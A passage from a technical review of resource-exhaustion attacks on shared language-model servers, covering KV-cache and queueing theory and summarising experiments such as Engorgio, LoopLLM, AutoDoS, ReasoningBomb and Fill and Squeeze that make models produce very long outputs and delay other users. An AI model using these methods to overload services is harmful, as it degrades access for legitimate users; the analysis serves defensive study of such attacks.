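where F is the number of cached tokens across all running requests, a is the size of the KV cache per token in bytes, and BW is the GPU's memory bandwidth. The constant b covers work that does not depend on the cache, including fetching the weights. The proposition assumes that memory traffic limits decode, as it usually does. Everyone in the batch shares the slowdown, even if one customer's requests account for most of the cache.

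**Proposition 3: a waiting request that does not fit in free memory can block the queue.** This head-of-line blocking, described earlier, requires a scheduler that never skips ahead. It lasts until enough memory becomes free or the first request leaves the queue. For example, with 100 blocks free and 16 tokens per block, a 2,000-token prompt cannot start because it needs 125 blocks. A 50-token prompt behind it must also wait, although it needs only four. The blocked prompt may come from an ordinary customer, while long generations already in the batch hold the memory it needs.

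### Filling the cache of a 48 GB GPU

The propositions imply that the harm a request does to other users depends largely on how much memory it occupies. Wang and colleagues used an L40S GPU, which NVIDIA lists with 48 GB of memory, and let vLLM use 90% of it, or 43.2 GB. Qwen3-8B's weights take 16.4 GB, which leaves 26.8 GB. Each cached token takes 147,456 bytes, so this space can hold very roughly 180,000 tokens, or somewhat fewer once the engine's working memory is included.

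| Request on Qwen3-8B | Cached tokens at full length | Requests that fill the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 500-token prompt, 500-token answer | 1,000 | 180 |
| 500-token prompt, 10,000-token answer | 10,500 | 17 |
| Maximum length | 40,960 | 4 |

These counts assume that every request is near the end of its generation. If requests are spread evenly across stages, each holds less cache memory on average, so filling the cache would take about 33 of the 10,000-token generations or about 240 ordinary requests.

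The memory bandwidth gives the lowest possible time for each decode step:

- Reading the weights takes 16.4 / 864 seconds, or about 19 milliseconds.
- Reading a full cache of 26.5 GB takes another 31 milliseconds.
- The total is about 50 milliseconds, 2.6 times as long as with an almost empty cache.

A 500-token answer would therefore take about 25 seconds to generate instead of 9.5. The slowdown would be noticeable, but the service would still work. It would also be gradual, because seventeen long generations that started together would take about six minutes to fill the cache.

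A healthy server with 240 ordinary requests would have equally slow steps, but each step would produce 240 tokens, compared with only 33 for the long requests.

Measurements by Wang and colleagues support the linear relationship in Proposition 2 better than they support its slope. With 16 simultaneous requests, cache use accounted for 98% of the variation in the interval between tokens. But the cache was never more than 9.13% full, so the result for a full cache is an extrapolation. The intervals ranged from 8 to 65 milliseconds, but reading that much cache would take only a few milliseconds, so other work that grows with load, such as prefill in the same steps, probably caused much of the increase.

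### The cost of recovery after preemption

Once the cache is nearly full, requests already running can use up the remaining space. Seventeen requests together need about one new block per step, so 100 free blocks would last less than five seconds. The engine must then preempt a request.

Wang and colleagues give two formulas for the recovery time of a request with L cached tokens. Recomputing a discarded cache takes as long as a prefill over all L tokens. Reloading a copy from main memory takes a time equal to the cache's size divided by the bandwidth of the link between that memory and the GPU.

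For a 10,000-token request on Qwen3-8B, the cache is about 1.47 GB. NVIDIA lists 64 GB per second for the L40S's link in both directions combined, or about 32 GB per second each way. At that rate, copying the cache out would take at least 46 milliseconds, and copying it back would take about as long. Recomputing the cache, as vLLM does by default, would be slower, taking nearly half a second even at the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

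Wang and colleagues describe recomputation time as growing with the square of L, which holds when attention dominates the work. In Qwen3-8B, however, a rough estimate is that attention accounts for only about a sixth of the operations at 10,000 tokens and less than half even at the model's maximum length. Recomputation time for this model therefore grows faster than L but much more slowly than the square of L over much of the range.

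The larger problem is that a small increase in memory use can trigger a lot of repeated work. A running request that needs one more 16-token block can force the engine to evict another request and later recompute thousands of tokens. The engine also puts the evicted request at the front of the waiting queue. If that request has 10,000 tokens, it needs 625 free blocks to resume, so it can cause the head-of-line blocking described in Proposition 3.

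The choice of which request to evict affects how much extra work eviction creates and which user is delayed. Mitzenmacher and Shahout describe a scheduler called Trail that stops preempting a request once it has completed a set fraction of its predicted work, because eviction creates more extra work as the request's cache grows. vLLM's policy of evicting the most recently admitted request often limits this extra work too. During an attack, however, it can keep an old, long generation running while evicting the request of an ordinary user who has just arrived.

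### How much demand the cache can sustain

Blocking and preemption can be temporary. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, calculate when they become a permanent overload. They measure each request in token-steps, the sum of its cached tokens over all its steps, as in the earlier Qwen3-8B example. For a prompt of s tokens and an answer of o tokens, the total is approximately

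g ≈ s × o + o²/2

A cache with room for M tokens can supply at most M token-steps per step. If each step takes b seconds, the highest request rate that the server can sustain is

μ = M / (b × E[g])

Nie and colleagues prove that if requests arrive faster than μ, the backlog grows without limit under any scheduling policy. They also prove that the server is stable at arrival rates below μ(1 − δ), where δ is the largest request's share of the cache, provided the scheduler admits waiting work whenever it fits.

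On the L40S, with M at 180,000 and steps of 50 milliseconds, the formula gives these limits:

| Traffic, all with 500-token prompts | Sustainable requests per second |
|---|---|
| Every answer has 500 tokens | 9.6 |
| 1% of answers have 10,000 tokens | 3.9 |
| The same 1%, with a cap of 4,096 tokens | 7.6 |

A service that receives six requests per second would be stable in the first case and overloaded in the second. Continuous batching removes much of the delay that one long request causes, but it doesn't add the memory needed for a steady stream of them. The cap reduces memory use by a larger proportion than it reduces answer length, because the memory a long answer uses grows with the square of its length.

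The formula closely predicted real throughput under ordinary workloads. In tests of Llama-3-8B on an A100, predicted and measured rates differed by 2% to 8%. With eight copies of the model on separate GPUs, they differed by 3.4%. Nie and colleagues did not test attack traffic, and they estimated the step time from samples of similar requests. The theory also assumes that preemption adds no overhead, so a server that often recomputes evicted requests would sustain lower throughput than the formula predicts.

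The theory assumes that each request is small compared with the cache, but a maximum-length Qwen3-8B request would fill 23% of it. With requests that long, the two theorems do not establish whether the server is stable at arrival rates between 77% and 100% of μ.

### From a costly request to a service failure

A slower server can still meet its users' needs. Gu and colleagues give a simple test for a request that passes through several stages in sequence. Suppose the request normally takes T seconds and one stage accounts for a fraction f of that time. If that stage becomes A times as slow, the whole request takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. It misses a deadline of D seconds only if

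A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

An assistant might normally take 10 seconds to answer, including 8 seconds of decode. If users will wait 30 seconds, decode must become more than 3.5 times as slow before the service fails them. The 2.6-fold slowdown from a full cache would raise the total to about 23 seconds, which is within that limit but would exceed a limit of 20 seconds. The formula excludes time in the queue, and head-of-line blocking for 20 seconds would make the answer miss either deadline.

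Gu and colleagues set out six conditions that decide whether a higher cost inside a model becomes a failure of the service:

| Condition | How it affects a shared language-model service |
|---|---|
| Share of the critical path | A slower stage matters less if it takes up little of the total response time |
| Slack | The attack must slow the stage enough to use up the margin before the deadline |
| Existing caps | A token limit or timeout can turn a delay into an incomplete or refused answer |
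| Accumulation | Queues and occupied memory can prolong the effect of a temporary burst |
| Sharing | Co-tenants suffer if they depend on the same GPU, cache or scheduler |
| Fallback | The application may retry, switch models or give up when an answer is late |

A service's spare capacity can matter more than an attack's amplification factor. One attack in the survey, GateDrain, raised demand on a shared cloud service only 2.16-fold. Because the service was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary users rose 2.26- to 12.8-fold, depending on the pattern of request arrivals.

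A cap may also be too high to provide much protection. The survey cites a study in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above their typical output. Tighter controls can replace one kind of damage with another. In a multi-model pipeline, defenses against the AESOP attack forced a choice between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

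Much of the survey's evidence comes from computer vision, particularly systems for autonomous vehicles. The same reasoning applies to language-model services, but some of the conditions have less direct evidence there. Fallback is especially important to check in a real deployment, because an application that automatically retries late requests adds load to an already overloaded server.

### Other schedulers and larger deployments

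The propositions describe a particular kind of server, and Proposition 3 depends most on the scheduler. If the scheduler can skip a request that doesn't fit in the free memory, short requests behind it can still start. But a steady flow of short requests could then keep taking that memory, so that a legitimate long request never gets enough.

Fair queuing serves customers in turn instead of in order of arrival. It can prevent one customer's backlog from delaying everyone else's requests, but Wang and colleagues note that the cache held by running requests still slows decode. The limit that Nie and colleagues derived also still applies. If total demand exceeds μ, some backlog must grow, although a fair scheduler may confine it to the customer responsible. That requires the service to recognize when several accounts belong to the same customer.

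Head-of-line blocking can also begin before memory is full. Wang and colleagues examined the code of SGLang, another open-source engine, and found that it reserved space for up to 4,096 future output tokens per request. In a pool of 180,000 tokens, about 39 requests with 500-token prompts could reserve all the space if each allowed a long answer. New requests would then wait even though much of the physical cache was empty.

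Running many replicas, or separate copies of the model, raises the number of long requests needed to fill every cache. Eight L40S replicas could hold about 137 requests of 10,500 tokens, compared with 17 on one GPU. But the replicas do not share free memory, so a load balancer that assigns requests in rotation, regardless of length, may fill one replica while others have room. The eight-GPU test by Nie and colleagues drew all requests from the same distribution of lengths, so it did not test this kind of imbalance.

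Splitting one copy of the model across several GPUs pools their memory. Two L40S GPUs could hold about 475,000 cached tokens, 2.6 times as many as one, because the pair stores the weights only once. With a full cache, each decode step would still take about 50 milliseconds, plus communication time, because memory and bandwidth both double.

Some providers instead run prefill and decode on different machines. A long prompt then does not compete directly with decode for computing time, but the decode machine must have room for the cache it receives. Nie and colleagues' formula does not cover this design, which has two queues with separate memory limits and a transfer between them.

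## Experiments that lengthen a single request

Researchers have found several ways to make a language model produce a very long answer, and they usually measure the result in output tokens.

### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced inputs optimized to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. They searched for these inputs in two ways, according to Müller and Quiring's *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024). A genetic algorithm evolves a pool of random inputs and can work without knowledge of the model. A gradient method calculates which changes to the input would increase energy use or running time, and it needs full access to the model.

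The 2021 experiments covered language and vision models on ordinary processors, GPUs and a simulated special-purpose chip. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), energy and latency rose roughly 30-fold on language models that the attacker had full access to. In a test on a commercial translation service, where the attacker lacked this access, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

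These results carry over poorly to current models. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that sponge examples packed more tokens into a sentence, which added work in a component that most current language models lack. When the researchers tried the method on Samantha, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, outputs averaged 285 tokens, compared with 314 for normal inputs.

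### Three ways to prolong an answer

Later attacks try to increase the number of decode steps. One approach is to delay the end token, which the model has some probability of producing at each step. If that probability were always 1 in 300, answers would average about 300 tokens and only 3% would reach a cap of 1,024. If an attacker cut it to 1 in 10,000, about 90% would reach that cap, but only 44% would reach a cap of 8,192, because even a small chance of stopping adds up over thousands of steps. Real probabilities vary from step to step, but attackers face the same difficulty.

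Another approach is to make the model repeat itself. Once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, it becomes more likely to keep repeating it, and the answer may never end by itself. This also happens without an attacker. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes such repetition as a general problem in mainstream models and compares it to an infinite loop in a program.

An attacker can also provoke needless reasoning. Reasoning models reason for longer or shorter depending on the question, so a puzzle that seems to need many checks can trigger thousands of reasoning tokens. The text stays coherent and relevant, and the model can still stop normally. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call this "overthinking" and use "unbounded drift" for loops and other output that has strayed from the original task.

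### Delaying the end token

Dong and colleagues designed their attack, Engorgio, for an attacker with full access to the model. It uses gradients to find a short prompt, 32 tokens by default, that lowers the probability of the end token throughout the output. They tested it on 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and counted prompt and output tokens together.

On Samantha, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, the attack raised the average output length from 314 tokens to 3,952. On LLaMA-2-7B, a base model without chat training, ordinary outputs already averaged 819 tokens, and the attack raised the average to the cap of 1,024. The results also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. On the chat model StableLM, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 cut the average length under attack from 1,022 tokens to 514.

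Two later teams found Engorgio much weaker than first reported. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Vicuna-7B and got outputs of 285 tokens, against 233 for normal inputs. Dong and colleagues had reported 789 against 313 on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, under a cap half as high. Li and colleagues suggest that the original tests used text completion instead of chat, and Engorgio worked better when they removed the chat formatting. But Dong and colleagues had used chat templates for their fine-tuned models, so formatting is probably not the whole explanation.

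*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Engorgio prompts on ten models without using their internals. Three versions of the attack averaged between 282 and 731 output tokens, fewer than the 1,158 the same models averaged on simple factual questions. Engorgio is therefore mainly evidence about models that an attacker can download and study.

### Inducing repetition

Li and colleagues developed LoopLLM, an attack that appends 30 optimized tokens to an ordinary question so that the model starts copying a short pattern. They tested it with 100 ordinary questions on 12 open chat models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters. They also optimized prompts on two small Llama 3 models and sent those prompts to other models, including two commercial ones, to see whether the attack transferred.

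| Target | Access | Output cap | Normal output | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Full | 8,192 | 298 | 7,439 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 4,096 | 353 | 3,892 |
| StableLM-3B | Full | 1,024 | 222 | 712 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Transfer | 2,048 | 341 | 927 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transfer | 2,048 | 437 | 894 |

When the attacker had full access to the model, output came close to the cap on most models. Transferred prompts roughly doubled the output on Gemini 2.5 Flash and nearly tripled it on DeepSeek-V3.

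The paper's success rates are less informative than these averages. Li and colleagues ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as successful if at least three runs reached the cap. The 43% success rate on DeepSeek-V3 is the share of prompts that passed this test, and fewer than half of the individual runs may have reached the cap.

### Provoking needless work

AutoDoS, an attack described in *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to expand an ordinary question into many separate sub-questions, then revised the prompt according to how fully the target answered them. In tests on 11 models from six families, average outputs reached the cap of 16,384 tokens on GPT-4o-mini and 8,192 on a Qwen and a Ministral model.

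AutoDoS mostly lengthens the visible answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it produced an average of 11,585 output tokens, but reasoning models generated an average of only 1,187 reasoning tokens. Its prompts were also long, at 5,215 tokens.

Liu and colleagues designed ReasoningBomb to provoke long reasoning with a short, natural-looking prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write puzzles, rewarding it for those likely to trigger the most reasoning. A small network predicted the reasoning length from the internal state of a locally run model in about 0.2 milliseconds. Running each puzzle to the end could take up to 191 seconds and would have slowed training as the puzzles improved. The attacker therefore needs full access to some open model but only ordinary access to the target. ThinkTrap, which also attacks services whose internals are hidden, optimizes its prompts using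 the target's responses. OverThink places decoy problems in material that the model retrieves.

The tests covered seven open models and three commercial ones, with output caps of 32,768 and 64,000 tokens respectively. The most effective version, with prompts of up to 256 tokens, produced 18,759 output tokens on average. Results varied widely:

| Model | Simple factual questions | Competition mathematics | ReasoningBomb |
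|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 30,924 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Kimi-K2 (not a reasoning model) | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |

Much of the effect remained without the special training. Liu and colleagues asked the same 8-billion-parameter model to write hard puzzles, with its own reasoning switched off, and the puzzles led to an average of 13,904 output tokens. Training raised that average by about 35%. The ranking of attacks also depends on the target, since AutoDoS produced more tokens than ReasoningBomb on Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 32,285.

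### Why the headline factors cannot be compared

The best-known figures for these attacks measure different things:

| Attack | Headline figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples | About 30-fold | Energy and time, against normal inputs |
| Engorgio | 2- to 13-fold | Total tokens, against normal inputs |
| LoopLLM | Over 90% | Output tokens, as a share of the cap |
| AutoDoS | Over 250-fold | Response time, against normal inputs |
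| ReasoningBomb | 286.7-fold | Output tokens, against the attacker's own prompt |

ReasoningBomb's output-to-prompt ratio of 286.7 comes from a version with shorter prompts, which averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096 tokens of output. Ordinary requests can also have a high ratio, such as 96.6 for the competition mathematics problems. Shortening the prompt while the output stays the same raises the ratio, but it saves the operator little because prompt tokens take little compute to process.

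Liu and colleagues report that their attack produces 6 to 7 times as many output tokens as normal queries, but this factor depends on which queries count as normal. They used 100 simple factual questions, which averaged 1,158 tokens, and 10 harder reasoning questions, which averaged about 4,267. The attack's average of 18,759 tokens is 16 times the average for the simple questions and 4.4 times the average for the harder ones. The reported factor matches a calculation that gives the two sets equal weight. Weighting every question equally would give a factor of about 13. Compared with the mathematics problems, the factor is only 1.6.

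The 250-fold figure for AutoDoS has a similar weakness. It comes from one of four models in the paper's latency test:

| Model family | Normal latency | Latency under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 0.586 s | 147.3 s | 251 |
| Qwen | 0.769 s | 81.1 s | 106 |
| Llama | 1.430 s | 148.5 s | 104 |
| Gemma | 4.632 s | 93.8 s | 20 |

Ministral and Llama took almost the same time under attack. Ministral's slowdown factor is more than twice as large only because it normally answered faster.

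### How the output cap sets the factor

Suppose a fraction q of attacked requests reach an output cap of C tokens, and the others average r tokens. If normal answers average L tokens, the amplification factor in output tokens is

A = [qC + (1 − q)r] / L

When nearly every attacked request reaches the cap, q is close to 1 and the factor is roughly C / L. The factor then depends more on the operator's settings and the choice of normal requests than on the attack.

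For realistic values of L, one can use measurements by Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*. On ordinary assistant prompts, Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens and GPT-5 averaged 1,933. If an attack always reached the cap, the factors would be:

| Normal output | Cap of 5,000 tokens | Cap of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 310 tokens | 16 | 106 |
| 1,933 tokens | 2.6 | 17 |

The factor for the same perfectly successful attack could therefore range from 2.6 to 106. Raising the cap increases the factor about 6.6-fold in each row without making the model any easier to attack.

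Engorgio's attack on the Samantha model multiplied the average output length by nearly the ratio of the token cap to the normal length. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the average rose from 232 to 944, a factor of 4.1, compared with a ratio of 4.4. With a cap of 4,096, it rose from 314 to 3,952, a factor of 12.6, compared with a ratio of about 13.

The approximation works less well for ReasoningBomb, because many of its outputs end before the cap. GPT-5 averaged 6,783 tokens under a limit of 64,000, so its factor reflects how long the model reasoned before stopping, not the limit. On Nemotron-3, the version with the shortest prompts averaged 32,530 tokens, just under the cap of 32,768, and a higher cap might have produced a much larger factor.

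Results would be easier to compare if each paper reported the cap on output length, the share of requests that reached it, and the normal output length for similar tasks. Direct measurements of energy or time would also help, since both grow faster than output length.

### Ordinary prompts with very long answers

A user can also get an extremely long answer by asking for one. Feiglin and colleagues built BenchOverflow from nine kinds of plain-language request, including requests for thousands of items, for the full text of books, and for stories with no stopping point. The prompts contain no optimized text and do not try to bypass safety rules. The researchers tested nine models, capped answers at 5,000 tokens, and ran 100 prompts of each kind four times. They used ordinary assistant conversations as a baseline.

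All nine models wrote longer answers than they did on the baseline. Answers reached the cap most consistently when the request specified a very large amount of text or called for content that takes many tokens to write, such as long lists of numbers in words. Role-play and broad requests for "all" items in a category usually had a smaller effect.

Refusing a request did not always save resources. Several models, including GPT-5, declined but still generated thousands of tokens of explanation or partial answer. When requests asked for output of a stated length, the share of responses classed as refusals ranged from 10% for GPT-5 to 82% for Qwen-3-4B.

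GPT-4o generated BenchOverflow's prompts under instructions to help test the models' weaknesses, so the prompts are deliberate stress tests even when their wording is innocent. BenchOverflow doesn't measure how often real customers send such requests. A teacher might want a thousand quiz questions, so the wording of a request does not reveal the sender's intent.

Output length is also weak evidence of malice. In the ReasoningBomb tests, ordinary competition problems produced 11,926 tokens on average, and some models generated more tokens on these problems than other models did under attack. An operator who suspended every account with very long outputs would lose many legitimate customers. Repetitive output is easier to handle because an endless loop is rarely useful, so the operator can stop it without deciding whether an attacker or a model fault caused it.

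It is also hard to say how much output a task needs. Feiglin and colleagues added a conciseness reminder to the ordinary prompts. GPT-5's answers became 29% shorter, and the share judged fully correct stayed about the same, at 94.2% compared with 93.2%. Claude Sonnet's became 64% shorter, but the fully correct share fell from 90.2% to 76.8%. Some normal output is evidently unnecessary, but the amount depends on the model, and an operator cannot infer it from the length of an answer.

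### From one request to a shared server

Most of these experiments measure one request at a time, often on small open models. Engorgio's largest target had 30 billion parameters, LoopLLM's largest open target had 13 billion, and both teams mostly capped output at 1,024 tokens because they had limited computing resources. Output length alone does not show whether other users sharing the same hardware are delayed.

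The latency test in *Crabs* also reports throughput, which for Qwen fell from 1.301 requests per second to 0.012. These numbers are one divided by the latencies of 0.769 and 81.134 seconds. They describe a server that handles requests one after another, and do not separately measure the effect on other users of a shared service.

Liu and colleagues tested a mix of ordinary and attack requests, but on a system where each request occupied all eight GPUs and the rest waited in order of arrival. With a cap of about 32,000 tokens and attacks making up 10% of requests, ordinary throughput fell from 8.52 to 4.28 requests per minute. The attacks took 64.3% of the computing time, so each ran about 16 times as long as an ordinary request. If ordinary requests had taken the same time in both runs, their throughput should have fallen by about 64%, not 50%, so the runs were not perfectly matched. More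 importantly, continuous batching would let many ordinary requests run alongside each attack.

Dong and colleagues tested Engorgio on a rented cloud endpoint with three GPU configurations. Ordinary requests took about as long to process as before, but they waited longer in the queue, even when one client in ten or five in a hundred was an attacker. The longer waits are direct evidence of harm to other users, but the test covered only a small service running a single 2023-era model.

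## Experiments on shared servers: do other users suffer?

In published tests, attacks have lengthened other users' average wait for a first token by anywhere from a few milliseconds to more than a minute and a half. Much of the difference depends on whether the attack uses up the KV cache.

Four teams have measured these effects on servers they controlled. Wang and colleagues, whose propositions on shared servers appear above, tested several attacks on vLLM and SGLang. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) mixed a small share of attack requests into ordinary traffic. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent attack prompts to two servers at a low, steady rate. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) overloaded some of the GPUs that ran a model while others sat idle.

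| Test | Hardware | Engine and model | Load | Attack requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, small test | One L40S | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | Batch size of 16 | 50–75% of requests |
| Wang, main test | One L40S | vLLM, three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters | Random arrivals of short instructions | 73 to 4,613 per run |
| Chatter Attack | One A800 | vLLM, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | 20 requests a minute | Mostly 10% of requests |
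| ThinkTrap, small server | Four RTX 2080 Ti | Transformers library, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 10 requests a minute | Apparently all |
| ThinkTrap, large server | Eight Ascend 910B | MindIE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | 10 requests a minute | Apparently all |
| RepetitionCurse | 2 to 32 A800 | vLLM, 13 mixture-of-experts models | Batches of 16,384 prompt tokens | Half or all of each batch |

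### Long answers on a server with memory to spare

In their small test, Wang and colleagues used LoopLLM, the attack described earlier that makes a model repeat itself. Attacks made up 50% to 75% of the requests, but ordinary users' time to first token (TTFT) rose by only 3% to 5.7%, and their time per output token (TPOT) rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that, with continuous batching, attacks on output length mostly slow the attacker's own requests.

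The small batch probably explains much of this result. The KV cache on this GPU holds roughly 180,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B, so 16 requests would have to average more than 11,000 tokens each to fill it. Wang and colleagues give no arrival rate for the test. If they kept 16 requests running and started a new one only when another finished, no request had to wait. The test is good evidence that a long answer does little harm when the server has spare capacity, but it does not show that this would be the case during an attack.

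Miao and colleagues tested a server with far more room. Their attack makes a reasoning model doubt its own work and keep reconsidering, up to an output cap of 16,384 tokens. They sent 20 requests a minute, two of them attacks, and report that TTFT rose two- to threefold. In a separate 3,000-second run, they used a version of the attack that does not need access to the model's internals, and recorded these averages:

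| | Ordinary traffic | With 10% attack requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests running | 2.2 | 17.4 |
| KV cache in use | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| TTFT | 22.4 ms | 40.1 ms |
| Output speed | 78.8 tokens/s | 60.3 tokens/s |

Time to first token (TTFT) rose 1.8-fold in this run, but no user would notice the increase, which was only 18 milliseconds, or about one decode step. The slower output matters more, because a 500-token answer would take 8.3 seconds instead of 6.3 if the speeds are per request, as they appear to be.

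This model's published dimensions imply 57,344 bytes of KV cache per token, so an 80 GB A800 has room for about a million tokens, or some 60 full-length attack requests. At 60 tokens per second, a full-length answer takes about four and a half minutes, so two attack requests arriving each minute would keep about nine running at once. Ordinary requests would bring the total to about 12. Miao and colleagues do not explain why they recorded 17.4, but most of the cache was free either way.

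Miao and colleagues also varied the attack share from 1% to 100%. They report noticeable fluctuations in response time at 1%, but an attack request then arrives only once every five minutes, so usually no more than one would be running. Large delays to other users are therefore unlikely. At 100%, about 90 long requests would overlap and hold roughly three quarters of the cache, even before allowing for slower decoding. This fits the severe congestion that Miao and colleagues report at the higher shares.

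### When the KV cache fills

In their main test, Wang and colleagues used vLLM's default settings, which allow many more than 16 requests at once. They compared four attacks. LoopLLM and Engorgio, described earlier, prolong the answer. ExtendAttack makes a reasoning model work through many trivial sub-tasks. Their own attack, Fill and Squeeze, keeps the KV cache close to full, using either plain-text prompts or ExtendAttack. It relies on response timing, which can reveal memory pressure to outsiders.

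The table gives ordinary users' mean TTFT, averaged over five runs:

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0.13 s | 0.10 s |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 3.46 s | 1.07 s |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 10.55 s | 13.29 s |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 s | 97.83 s | 5.31 s |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack | 35.95 s | 104.50 s | 16.08 s |

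With plain-text prompts, Fill and Squeeze multiplied the average wait by about 75 on Qwen3-8B and 742 on Gemma3-12B. Gu and colleagues call an assistant unusable if it takes 30 seconds to begin responding, and the Gemma server took more than 90. Each run cost the attacker less than a dollar in token charges.

The same table weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers. The claim holds for Engorgio, which caused no preemptions on Qwen3-8B even with 4,613 requests. But LoopLLM, which had little effect in the small test, caused 1,104 preemptions on the same model and GPU and lengthened the average wait 12-fold. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone delayed users more than Fill and Squeeze did with plain-text prompts. When Wang and colleagues switched to reasoning tasks, ExtendAttack raised TTFT on Qwen3-8B to 20.11 seconds, close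 to the 21.32 seconds for plain-text Fill and Squeeze. An attacker can evidently fill the cache with long answers alone, without tracking how full it is.

The averages also hide large differences between users. On Qwen3-8B under plain-text Fill and Squeeze, the 99th-percentile TTFT was 400 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests account for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in the mean. On Gemma3-12B, the 99th percentile was 168 seconds and the mean was 98, so most users probably had a long wait. Under LoopLLM on the DeepSeek model, the mean was 1.07 seconds, higher than the 99th percentile of 0.56. The slowest 1% of requests must therefore have waited about 50 seconds or more on average, while the rest waited at most 0.56 seconds.

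Users whose answers had already started also suffered. On Qwen3-8B, plain-text Fill and Squeeze raised TPOT from 35 to 194 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer would take 97 seconds instead of 17. This 5.6-fold slowdown is about twice what the theory section estimates for reading a full cache. Pauses after preemption and the work of rebuilding evicted caches probably account for much of the difference.

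Preemption counts are a poor guide to how long new users wait. LoopLLM caused 3,414 preemptions on Gemma3-12B, compared with 1,367 for plain-text Fill and Squeeze, yet the average wait was 28 times shorter. A further test on Qwen3-8B gave a similar result:

| Version of Fill and Squeeze | Attack requests | Preemptions | Mean TTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 205 | 268 | 12.12 s |
| Long requests only | 508 | 854 | 3.57 s |
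| Short requests only | 3,462 | 0 | 0.095 s |

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the delay to head-of-line blocking. They recorded requests piling up in the queue during an attack while the cache stayed nearly full, which supports this explanation. The short requests did no harm because they never filled the cache, even though there were 17 times as many of them as in the complete attack.

TTFT on Llama-3.1-8B did not increase substantially under any of the attacks. It was 144 milliseconds without an attack and 127 under plain-text Fill and Squeeze, which caused only 27 preemptions. TPOT still rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to a maximum length of 8,192 tokens and its tendency to finish early. Llama 3.1 can accept 128,000 tokens, so the limit presumably came from their configuration. They did not rerun the model with a higher limit,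 which would have shown how much the limit contributed.

### A small server that ran out of capacity

The ThinkTrap result looks much more alarming. Li, Wang and colleagues report that sending a service a few of their prompts a minute, each designed to draw a long answer, cut its throughput to about 1% of normal and lengthened the time to first token up to 100-fold.

On the small server, Li and colleagues sent 100 attack prompts at ten a minute, with an output cap of 32,768 tokens. Each prompt kept the server working for about four minutes. Memory use on the busiest GPU rose from no more than 4 GB to 8 GB by the 80th prompt, after which many requests failed or timed out. The GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti, is a consumer card with 11 GB of memory, and the software uses some of that.

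Tests with lower output caps indicate that this server could handle very little. It remained stable with a cap of 128 tokens but slowed significantly at 256. At ten answers per minute, those caps amount to 21 and 43 tokens per second, so the server's total capacity was probably between those rates. By contrast, in the Chatter Attack test, a single request generated about 60 tokens per second even during the attack, and some 17 requests ran at once.

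The software may explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues ran the model in the Transformers library, which researchers use mainly to load and test models, rather than in a dedicated serving engine. At the capacity estimated above, ten ordinary 500-token chat answers a minute would also have overloaded the server. Li and colleagues describe no ordinary traffic alongside the attack, so the test shows how the server coped with the attack prompts but does not directly measure other users' delays.

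It is also unclear which test produced the 1% figure. The introduction to *ThinkTrap* mentions 16 Ascend processors and five requests a minute, which matches neither set-up described later in the paper. In their slides for *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a rate of 5 to 10 requests a minute and call the system a simulated deployment. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence about commercial services.

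The large server is a better comparison. It had eight Ascend 910B processors with 64 GB of memory each and ran MindIE, a serving engine that took requests in the order they arrived. Ten attack prompts a minute eventually brought this service down too, even with a detector that stopped repetitive answers. Li and colleagues do not give the output cap for this server. If the cap was again 32,768 tokens, about 30 full-length answers would have filled the memory left after loading the model, and 30 prompts arrived every three minutes.

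The service stayed up when Li and colleagues replaced the scheduler with one that limited each request to a fixed number of tokens per turn, such as 1,024. But they give two different accounts of what happens when a request reaches the limit. In one passage, it goes to the back of the queue and resumes later. In another, the scheduler ends it and frees its resources. If the scheduler ended requests, it was an output cap, and the test provides little evidence about whether taking turns would protect a server.

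### Overloading part of a mixture-of-experts model

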